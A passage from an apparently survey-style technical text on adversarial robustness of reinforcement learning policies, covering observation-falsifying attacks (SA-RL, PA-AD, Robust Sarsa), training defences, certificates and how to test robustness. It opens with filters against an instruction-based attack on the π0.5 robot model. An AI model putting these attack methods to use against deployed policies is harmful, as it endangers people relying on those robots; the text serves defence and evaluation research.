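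Cleaning up the text makes the attack less successful, and more thorough cleaning helps more. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested several filters on π0.5 with the Goal tasks, where the attack succeeded 95% of the time without a filter. Removing punctuation lowered this to 58%, and correcting the spelling lowered it to 32%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one from a list of known tasks lowered it to 7% and kept 94% of the model's normal success. That last filter suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but it would remove the reason for using written language on a robot meant to accept any request.

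## Can a policy be trained or proved to withstand bounded perturbations?

An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that does at least as well as every other from every starting state, and that policy never needs to choose actions at random. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that neither has to be true when an adversary can falsify the observations. Training can still make a policy more robust, but a single best policy may not exist.

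### A problem with no best policy

The proof uses the three-state problem in which false observations cut the best policy's return from 100 to 0. The states form a ring, and at each step the policy either stays or moves to the next state. Moving earns 1 in the first state, and staying earns 1 in the other two. Without an adversary, the best policy leaves the first state and then stays put. The adversary can show the policy any state, so it makes the policy stay in the first state and move from the other two.

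This adversary cannot influence a policy that ignores its observations. The table gives the returns, with a discount factor of 0.99, of policies that stay with a fixed probability whatever they observe. Zhang and colleagues give the rows for probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other two follow from the same equations.

| Probability of staying | Starting in first state | Second state | Third state |
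|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Only the policy that always stays can guarantee 100 from the second and third states. If any observation could make a policy move, the adversary would show it that observation. But always staying earns nothing from the first state, where tossing a coin earns 50. No policy is best from every starting state, so the designer has to decide which ones matter most.

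The theorem covers policies without memory. In this problem, a policy with memory that was given its starting state could ignore the observations, track its position from its own moves, and earn 100 from any state.

### How much a changed action can cost

The theorem behind the maximal action difference attack can now be stated in full. With $V$ for the policy's value without interference and $\tilde V$ for its value under the optimal adversary, Zhang and colleagues prove that

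$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max} .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1.

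With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Every return lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so an adversary cannot reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives a tighter limit only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. At the fork with the plank, errors could shift an action's probability by 0.3. The bound would then be about 6,000 times the largest reward, which is too loose to be useful.

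The constant is so large because two effects multiply. The adversary can interfere at each of the roughly 100 steps that count at this discount factor, and each changed action can affect the 100 or so steps after it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original derivation omitted a factor. The correction makes the constant $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000 times the largest reward, but hardly changes the conclusion.

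A distance of 0.01 is strict. For a robot policy that adds normally distributed noise to one motor command, a false observation must shift the average command by no more than a fortieth of the noise's standard deviation. A DQN policy always takes its preferred action, so the distance is either 0 or 1, and the original bound is useless if the adversary can change the action in even one state. Andam and colleagues prove a version that averages the distance over the states the policy normally visits. It tolerates such states only if they make up less than 1% of visits.

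The theorem therefore guarantees little by itself. It is mainly useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little when their observations change.

### Penalizing sensitivity

The most direct method adds a penalty for sensitivity to the usual training loss. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues penalize the same quantity that their maximal action difference attack tries to maximize. For DQN, the penalty in each state is

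$$\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\tilde s, a) - Q(\tilde s, a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\},$$

where $a^*$ is the action the policy prefers when it observes the true state. The penalty shrinks as $a^*$ pulls further ahead of the alternatives under the worst permitted observation, and stops shrinking once its lead reaches the small constant $c$.

Training must find that worst observation repeatedly, and a gradient search, like those used in attacks, may miss it. The alternative is to compute limits on the network's output that hold for every permitted input. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and upper limit for each number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 0.1, one layer computes $x + 1$ and $x$, and the next subtracts the second from the first. The answer is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two numbers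 as unrelated and gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer. More careful methods narrow the range by tracking some of the relations between the numbers. The range always contains the true worst case, so training that narrows it also limits the true worst case.

The table compares ordinary PPO policies with policies trained using the penalty and gradient search. The attacked return is the lowest return under any of five attacks. These attacks included Robust Sarsa but not SA-RL, which did not yet exist.

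| | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Simply attacking the policy during training worked badly in the same experiments. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, the Hopper policy earned a reward of only 174 and the Humanoid policy 234, even when tested without an attack. The interference apparently kept the policies from learning the task.

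### Losses that anticipate the attack

The smoothing penalty treats all changes of action alike, although some cost far more than others. RADIAL, a method published by Oikarinen and colleagues in 2021, takes this into account. It uses output bounds to find the lowest and highest probability that any permitted observation could give each action. It then computes the training loss for an imaginary worst-case policy:

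$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \text{lowest possible } \pi(a \mid \tilde s) & \text{if } a \text{ is better than average,} \\ \text{highest possible } \pi(a \mid \tilde s) & \text{if } a \text{ is worse than average.} \end{cases}$$

The method bounds each probability separately, so its worst case may combine values that no single false observation could produce. When that happens, the loss is higher than any real attack on that decision could cause.

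In another respect it is too optimistic, because it judges the actions as if nobody would interfere later. At the fork, it therefore favours the plank, which is the better choice only without an adversary. WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead learns a value for each action that, like Nakanishi and colleagues' $\tilde Q$, allows for later interference:

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', a')\Big].$$

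The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that some permitted observation would make the policy take in state $s'$. WocaR can use output bounds to identify these actions without running an attack, so it can learn these values from ordinary rollouts. If the method learned them exactly, training would favour the detour.

### Alternating with an adversary

The paper that introduced SA-RL also used its adversary for training, in a method called ATLA. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, describes ATLA as alternating between updating the policy and updating a learned adversary that falsifies the policy's observations. The policy therefore trains against an adversary that keeps adapting to it. Shi and colleagues used the same idea when they retrained the walking robot against its adversary.

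Training the adversary requires extra rollouts, which penalties avoid. The policy may also learn to resist only the attacks that the adversary found. A variant called ATLA-SA adds the smoothing penalty and gives the policy a memory of earlier observations. As in the three-state problem, memory helps because it makes the policy depend less on its latest observation.

### Why penalties work better together

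Researchers had noticed that adding the smoothing penalty to other methods usually improved them. Andam and colleagues explain this with a new bound:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big] + \alpha^A\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi, \pi^{\text{wc}})\big].$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in state $s$. The average over states uses $d^\pi$, the states the policy visits without interference. The constant $\alpha^A$ is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest advantage.

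Apart from a detail of PPO, RADIAL minimizes the first term, which measures the harm that bad actions do in states the policy normally visits. Under attack, the policy ends up in other states, where it may do much worse. The second term, the smoothing penalty, limits the damage from this drift. A similar bound combines the smoothing penalty with WocaR's loss.

Andam and colleagues also automate the choice of the penalty's weight. Most methods fix this weight before training and need many trial runs to find a good value. Instead, they set the largest loss of return they will tolerate. The weight rises while the estimated loss is above that limit and falls once it is below.

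The table gives returns without an attack, then the lowest average return under Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. For each method and robot, 2,328 trained attackers were tested. The budgets are the same as in the earlier comparison of attacks.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
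| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| RADIAL with smoothing | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR with smoothing | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| Smoothing, automatic weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL with smoothing, automatic weight | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

Adding the smoothing penalty to RADIAL and WocaR raised both methods' returns under attack on every robot. Automatic weighting usually raised returns further, but it made the combined RADIAL method worse on HalfCheetah and the smoothing penalty slightly worse on Hopper. A third automatic method, related to WocaR, had a return of only 1,603 under attack on Walker2d.

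Andam and colleagues searched over training settings and reported the policy that did best under attack, so their results don't represent typical policies. They also average only the middle half of the rollouts, an odd choice for a robustness test because it leaves out the worst quarter. The best Walker2d policy's returns under Robust Sarsa had a standard deviation of about 2,000, so some rollouts must have gone much worse than the reported average.

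The automatic weighting does not give a guarantee either. If the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are positive, a tolerated loss of 20% is at most 20 times the largest reward. To prove that the smoothing method keeps the loss within that limit, the average total variation distance would have to be below 0.001. The implementation estimates the constants from observed rewards and leaves out part of the bound. A stricter tolerance can also reduce performance under attack. On HalfCheetah, the combined RADIAL method scored about 4,680 under Robust Sarsa with a tolerance of 20%, but only 888 with a tolerance of 10%.

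### The cost in clean performance

On each of the three robots, the policy with the highest return under attack was not the one with the highest clean return, meaning the return without an attack. On Hopper, the most robust policy had a clean return of 2,617, while the highest was 3,555. On Walker2d, the policy with the highest clean return, 6,403, earned only 185 under attack.

Still, the two goals do not always conflict. Adding the smoothing penalty to RADIAL improved both returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the penalty raised Humanoid's clean return by a quarter in the 2020 experiments. A policy that reacts less sharply to small changes may be easier to train.

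Some trade-off between robustness and clean return is unavoidable when the adversary can make states that require different actions look alike. In the three-state problem, for example, every guarantee above zero lowers clean return. But changing each pixel by one brightness level does not hide the ball in Pong, and a DQN policy trained with the smoothing penalty scored the maximum of 21 there both without an attack and under projected gradient descent. When the perturbed observation still contains the information needed to choose the right action, a loss of clean performance comes from the training method or the network, and a better method might avoid it.

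Too much smoothing lowers performance, because the least sensitive policy is one that ignores its observations. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies the same trade-off by pruning networks trained with PPO, which means removing some of their weights. A network with no weights left would always give the same output, so no false observation could change its behaviour, but it could hardly control a robot.

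### Certificates for single actions

A trained policy that survives every known attack may still fail under an untried one. A certificate rules out such failures with a proven lower bound on performance over the whole perturbation set.

The oldest approach certifies one decision at a time. If bounds on the network's outputs show that the preferred action still scores highest for every permitted observation, the adversary cannot change that action. CARRL, developed by Lütjens and colleagues, also uses such bounds to choose the action. It computes the lowest value each action could have, given the possible error in the observation, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The guarantee concerns the network's value estimates, which may be wrong. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a set of methods for certifying policies, notes that CARRL suits only problems with few observation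 values.

The Pong policy trained with gradient search kept its perfect score under attack, but output bounds could not certify any of its actions. Either the bounds were too loose or a stronger attack exists, and the test doesn't show which.

Wu and colleagues certify actions by adding noise instead. They average the policy's value estimates over many noisy copies of the observation, which makes the estimates change smoothly. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The action cannot change if the error's $\ell_2$ norm is at most

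$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big].$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With values of 0.55 and 0.50, $r$ is only $0.06\sigma$. More noise increases $\sigma$ but usually brings the two values closer together, so the best noise level depends on the game. Freeway policies tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited Pong.

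Those Pong certificates cover very small errors. A change of one brightness level in each of an Atari policy's 28,224 inputs has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.66, while even a certified radius of three times the noise would be less than 0.1.

### From actions to the whole rollout

If the adversary cannot change any action in a rollout, it cannot change the return. If even one action lacks a certificate, the return is no longer guaranteed, because the adversary may be able to change that action and lead the policy to states that nobody has checked. For environments without randomness, Wu and colleagues list the actions that the adversary could cause at each state, follow every branch to the end, and report the lowest return. Ten uncertified decisions with two possible actions each give 1,024 branches, so this search is practical only when most actions are certified.

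On Freeway, the resulting bound exactly matched the return under a projected gradient descent attack over a wide range of budgets. The worst-case return can be no higher than the return under an attack and no lower than the certified bound, so it is known exactly for those policies at those budgets. In Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small budgets.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly and let individual actions change. Their policy adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in every observation. Suppose it then succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody interferes. If the adversary's errors have a combined $\ell_2$ norm of at most $B$ over the whole rollout, the probability of success is still at least

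$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a total budget equal to the noise scale, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, and the guarantee is $\Phi(0.28) \approx 0.61$. If the budget is twice the noise scale, the guarantee drops to 0.24.

The formula comes from the least favourable case. In one such task, the rollout succeeds if just one of the random numbers is below $1.28\sigma$, which happens 90% of the time. An adversary with a budget of $\sigma$ can use all of it to raise that number. The rollout then succeeds only if the number was below $0.28\sigma$ before the adversary raised it, which happens 61% of the time.

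Kumar and colleagues prove that no adversary can do more damage than this bound allows, even one that watches the rollout and adapts. They first show that a randomized adversary is never stronger than the best deterministic one. They then move the deterministic adversary's budget, step by step, onto the first coordinate of the first observation. This doesn't change the worst case, because the noise is the same in all directions and only the size of the shift matters. Since the least favourable task could exist, improving the bound requires assumptions about the task or the policy.

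### Why long rollouts weaken the guarantee

The budget $B$ covers the whole rollout, whereas most attacks in earlier sections had a fresh budget at every step. Errors of size $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps have a combined norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. For the walking robot, 3-degree errors in all 1,500 orientation readings of a ten-second walk add up to $3\sqrt{1500} \approx 116$ degrees. To guarantee a 61% success rate against such errors, the robot would have to walk successfully nine times out of ten while the policy added noise with a standard deviation of 116 degrees to its orientation readings. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 degrees instead, the guaranteed success rate would be practically zero.

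Kumar and colleagues ran into the same problem. In pole balancing on a cart and a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps, the noisy policy's certified success rate was higher than an ordinary policy's measured success rate under attack. But for a full game of Pong, which ends when a player reaches 21 points, the certificate was useless. Each point in Pong is almost a new game, but the formula doesn't use this fact because it must also cover tasks in which one early error spoils everything that follows.

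Sampling also limits the guarantee, because testers have to estimate $p$ from rollouts. Even if a policy succeeded in all 10,000 rollouts, the number used in these experiments, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is at least 99.97%. With that bound, the guarantee falls to one half when the budget reaches about 3.4 times the noise scale.

### Conditions attached to a certificate

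These guarantees apply to the policy with noise, so the noise must also be added in deployment. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes lower bounds on total reward for several norms. It found that more noise made policies more robust but too much lowered their reward, so gaining robustness this way can also reduce clean performance.

A certificate also covers only the chosen perturbation set. If a camera slips enough to shift the image by one pixel, the change can easily exceed the $\ell_2$ budget, and then the proof does not apply. The rollouts used to estimate $p$ must also come from the same dynamics as deployment, so a policy certified in a simulator with a dry floor has no guarantee on a wet floor, even if its sensors are perfect.

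Certificates for average return can also hide disasters. A policy that always earns 100 has the same average as one that earns either 0 or 200 with equal probability. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a quantity that penalizes variation:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

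where $G$ is the return. With $\beta = -0.01$, the steady policy still scores 100, but the variable one scores only 57.

To make the calculation manageable, they assume that the adversary falsifies only the first observation. This is reasonable for $\ell_2$ budgets because Kumar and colleagues had proved that the worst case for a noisy policy takes this form.

Li and colleagues also tried to raise the certified bound through training. On a simulated lunar lander, the pole on a cart and a machine-replacement problem, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained for average return, especially at large budgets. This held even when the certificate was for average return. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds because the policies became too cautious.

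## How can a tester tell a robust policy from a weak attack?

Few policies have a useful robustness certificate, so most claims of robustness rest on failed attacks. An attack that succeeds within the budget proves that the policy has a weakness, but attacks can fail just because the search was poor.

A failed attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a HalfCheetah policy that had memory but no robustness training. Its return was 5,609 without an attack and 5,395 under random noise. It stayed above 4,000 under the critic gradient, maximal action difference and Snooping attacks, but fell to 2,899 under Robust Sarsa and −886 under SA-RL. Without the SA-RL test, a tester would have reported that the policy keeps about half its return in the worst case.

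SA-RL can fail too. In the same experiments, which covered seven policies for each of four robots, Robust Sarsa did more damage to five of the 28 policies than any of the 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries did. The optimal adversary is at least as strong as Robust Sarsa, so SA-RL probably failed to find it in some of these five cases, although the gaps are small enough that chance may explain others. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless wrote that training so many adversaries "guarantees the strength of this attack".

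### Thousands of attackers for one policy

SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust Sarsa each train a neural network before attacking, and the strength of the attack depends on settings such as the learning rate. To search these settings, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained 2,328 attackers against each policy (1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa). Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The ranges they list contain only 776 distinct settings, so they appear to have trained three attackers per setting, with different random seeds. Counting only distinct settings, their search is about four times as large as the biggest earlier ones.

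They also tested whether good attack settings carry over from one policy to another. They trained policies with six defences, attacked each policy with the same 432 PA-AD settings, and listed the strongest 5%, about 22 settings, for each. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share five settings have a similarity of 5/39, or 0.13. The similarities were low, so the strongest settings against one defence were mostly not among the strongest against another.

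Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, because Andam and colleagues don't report how much the list for a single policy changes when they retrain the attackers with new seeds. Either way, a tester who copies the settings of a published attack for a new policy may be running a weak attack, so each policy needs its own search.

### The chance of missing every strong attacker

Suppose that a share $p$ of all settings produce a strong attacker, and a tester tries $n$ settings at random. The probability that all of them are weak is

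$$(1-p)^n .$$

| Share of settings that are strong | 30 tries | 200 tries | 776 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 74% | 13% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 82% | 46% |

If a fraction $p$ of attack settings are strong, the tester needs to try about $3/p$ randomly chosen settings to reduce the chance of missing every strong one to 5%. That is 60 tries if 5% of settings are strong and 300 if 1% are.

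A smaller random search can therefore be enough when strong settings are fairly common. Andam and colleagues tried this with Robust Sarsa, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid had, but the larger ones came close. By the formula, 56 random tries have about a 6% chance of missing all of the strongest 5% of settings.

The formula assumes that the chosen type of attack can succeed with some setting. If it can't, $p$ is zero and more tries won't help. For example, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary on the negative of the walking robot's reward. That objective favoured keeping the robot upright, so trying more learning rates would not have helped. A tester therefore needs attacks with different objectives and designs as well as many settings of each.

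### Six defences tested again

Andam and colleagues used their attackers to compare five published defences with their own method, Advis. Like RADIAL, Advis uses bounds on the network's outputs to construct an imaginary worst-case policy. It then reweights ordinary rollouts by how much more or less likely their actions would be under that policy. This estimates the return under attack without extra rollouts or a second network, and the policy is trained to increase that return.

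The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest average return under any attacker. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD instead of SA-RL. The budgets, and the figures for the smoothing penalty, RADIAL and WocaR, are the same as in the earlier comparisons. The other three rows are new.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
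| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

A high clean return again did not indicate robustness. On Walker2d, ATLA's return fell from 6,132 to 222 under attack, with similar drops for the smoothing penalty and WocaR.

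Advis had the highest return under attack on every task, but its lead is less secure than it looks in the table. On HalfCheetah it beat RADIAL by only 83 points, while both methods' returns varied by more than 500 from rollout to rollout. On Walker2d, the average return was 2,155, with a standard deviation of 1,463. Andam and colleagues trained each method with only three random seeds, too few to show how much the results vary between training runs.

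They also tested each defence by itself, which meant removing the smoothing penalty that WocaR normally includes. When Andam and colleagues restored that penalty in their companion paper, WocaR beat Advis on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Advis still has the best result on Hopper in the two papers.

The comparison may be unfair to ATLA as well. Every method had 2 million training steps, but Zhang and colleagues had given ATLA 5 million on these tasks, since training against an adversary usually takes longer. Their ATLA-SA policy for Hopper had a return of only 631 under the Robust Sarsa attack after 2 million steps, compared with 2,244 after all 5 million.

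How researchers choose which policy to report also affects the figures. As in the companion paper, Andam and colleagues reported the policy that did best under attack, and they used the same attackers to choose the policy and to produce the results. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method, ranked them by their lowest return under four of the attacks that need less compute, and reported the median policy. The median better indicates what someone who trains a single policy should expect.

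The search took about 8,292 processor-hours per task across the six methods, or 1,382 per policy. PA-AD took about two thirds of that time. A 64-core machine could test one policy in less than a day, which is practical for a company about to deploy a robot. But these policies are small networks in a fast simulator, and the same search on a large vision-language-action model would take far more computing time.

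### Errors in earlier code

An attack can also fail because of a programming error. The maximal action difference attack needs random noise to leave its starting point, and the smoothing penalty can use the same search during training. Andam and colleagues found that the original software scaled this noise incorrectly. Early in training, when the budget was still small, the steps were so tiny that the search hardly moved, and training penalized much less sensitivity than it should have. Most later defences used this software and inherited the error.

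They also found that the code released with some methods differed from the papers. RADIAL's code minimized a different loss from the one in the paper. WocaR's code left out a weighting meant to give critical states more influence. It also used a perturbation of 0.01 in every task, whatever the actual budget, to work out which actions an adversary could cause. The published results for these methods may therefore not come from the methods the papers describe.

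### Why the average attacker misleads

After running the attackers, the tester has hundreds of returns to summarize. The mean estimates the return under attack settings picked at random, but the tester wants to know the lowest return. Andam and colleagues compared five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers. The policy with the highest mean and median ranked ahead of the only policy that never collapsed, even though some attackers had cut its return to almost nothing.

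They recommend two other measures. The minimum is the return under the strongest attacker. Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, is the average over the strongest share $\alpha$ of the attackers. If $G_{(1)} \le G_{(2)} \le \dots \le G_{(n)}$ are the returns under $n$ attackers in increasing order, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n .$$

Suppose 100 attackers test two policies. Policy A earns 5,000 under 95 of them and 0 under the other five, while policy B earns 4,000 under all of them.

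| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Median | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 4,500 | 4,000 |

Policy B is better for shares up to 25%, and policy A is better for larger shares. The Walker2d results had a similar crossover. Advis did better than the smoothing penalty over the strongest 2% of attackers or less, and worse over larger shares.

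Andam and colleagues suggest a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. However, $\alpha$ is a share of the tester's own list of attackers, so it does not measure how often attacks or failures occur in deployment. If the tester added 100 ineffective attacker settings to the list, policy A's CVaR for the worst 5% would rise from 0 to 2,500, even though the policy had not changed. CVaR is therefore useful for comparing policies that faced the same attackers and for showing whether the minimum is an isolated result.

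Useless settings do not affect the minimum, but choosing the attacker with the lowest average return favors lucky rollouts as well as strong attacks. Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong, returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, and the tester averages 50 rollouts for each attacker. The lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 350 below the true mean return. Estimating the chosen attacker's return from fresh rollouts alone removes this bias.

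### Signs of a weak search

Some facts about the optimal adversary hold for every policy, and a result that contradicts them reveals a poor search:

- A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so the lowest return cannot rise as the budget grows.
- The optimal adversary does at least as much damage as random noise or any simpler attack with the same budget.
- With a large enough budget, an adversary can show the policy the same observation at every step. The return should then fall at least to what the policy earns when it cannot see.

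The third check would help with the RADIAL policy for HalfCheetah, which earned a return of 4,054 without an attack. Under Robust Sarsa, its lowest return was 4,035 with a budget of 0.05, 4,036 with 0.075 and 4,028 with 0.15. The returns could be this flat because the policy is very robust or because the attack is too weak to find its weaknesses. SA-RL and PA-AD did no more damage, which favours robustness, but raising the budget until the policy fails would be a more direct test.

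A search can pass all three checks and still miss the optimal adversary.

### Estimating rare failures

Random testing has the same difficulty when the aim is to measure how often a policy fails in normal use. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied simulations of a humanoid that had to stay standing and a car that had to avoid the walls of a track. The adversary chose the humanoid's starting pose or the shape of the track from those that normally occur, without falsifying anything.

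The typical humanoid policy fell in about one of every 110,000 rollouts. A tester who picks starting poses at random needs more than 300,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. That is more rollouts than the policy needed for training, and a tester who runs fewer could easily conclude that the policy never falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, so it could account for the policy's improvement. To find a failure of the finished policy, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the policy only from the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the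 humanoid fell. For the car, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

The table gives the median number of rollouts needed to find one failure, over five policies for each task.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, also helped in most of the humanoid tests. In one case it found no failures because the policy had learned to handle all of those conditions, though it could still fail from others.

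Finding failures quickly doesn't show how common they are, because the tester has deliberately chosen dangerous starts. The remedy is to give each result a weight that corrects for the choice. Suppose that 1% of starts are hard, that the policy fails in one of every 100 hard starts, and that it never fails in easy ones. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the tester makes half of the starts hard, a failure occurs about once every 200 rollouts. Hard starts are now 50 times as common as they should be, so each failure counts as only a fiftieth. The estimate is $0.005 / 50 = 0.0001$, which is correct. In general,

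$$\hat p = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the start of rollout $t$, $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities in normal use and in the test, and $c_t$ is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most efficient choice makes $q$ proportional to $p$ times the square root of the failure probability.

To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, this method needed 15,000 rollouts for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For the car, it needed 750 instead of 11,000. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose. The last version was not the best, because reliability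 did not rise steadily during training.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to how the finished policy fails. If the finished policy has a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the starts that lead to it as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. The tester must also know how often each start occurs in normal use. When these conditions hold, the method can estimate a failure rate, which a worst-case search cannot.

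### What the software does

Testers can do much of this work with existing software such as Gimitest, from Gross and colleagues. It attaches to two functions that most reinforcement learning simulators share, one that starts a new episode and one that advances it by one step. The tester's own code can change the state or the observation before or after each call, and Gimitest records what happens. Gimitest does not supply a strong attack, so the quality of the test depends on what the tester adds. It also can't yet run tests in parallel, and running 2,328 attackers one after another would take about eight weeks.

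It is worth trying several search methods because they can find different failures. Gross and colleagues pushed a simulated lunar lander at the start of each episode and looked for pushes that made it fail. Random search, evolutionary search and a method that varies inputs already found to be revealing each found failures in different regions. For the pole on a cart, they looked for cases in which the policy succeeded from one start but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright, and found more than 100. These failures are almost certainly avoidable, since the same policy succeeded from a harder start.

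Advrl, the library that Andam and colleagues released with their paper, implements the main attacks on observations, including Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. It can run them in parallel on many processor cores, and it saves the settings, the random seeds and the reward from every episode. Andam and colleagues have focused so far on continuous control tasks, such as the MuJoCo robots.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, at every step or less often. In one type of attack, a language model receives the task, the current state and the reward, and generates a false state. The language model is not trained against the policy, so surviving this attack is probably much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a learned adversary.

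### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a claim of robustness only if the report describes the search behind it. At a minimum, it should give:

- the perturbation set, with the budget in physical units where possible, and results for several budgets (Advis's lowest return on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa was 3,190 with a budget of 0.05 but only 910 with 0.1);
- the number of policies trained with each method, and how the testers chose the one they report;
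- each type of attack, its objective, its access to the policy, and how long each attacker trained;
- the number of distinct settings tried, their ranges, and the number of random seeds for each;
- the clean return, the minimum and the CVaR at a stated share, with the spread between rollouts and between training runs;
- the result of running the strongest attacker again on fresh rollouts, and of the checks for a weak search;
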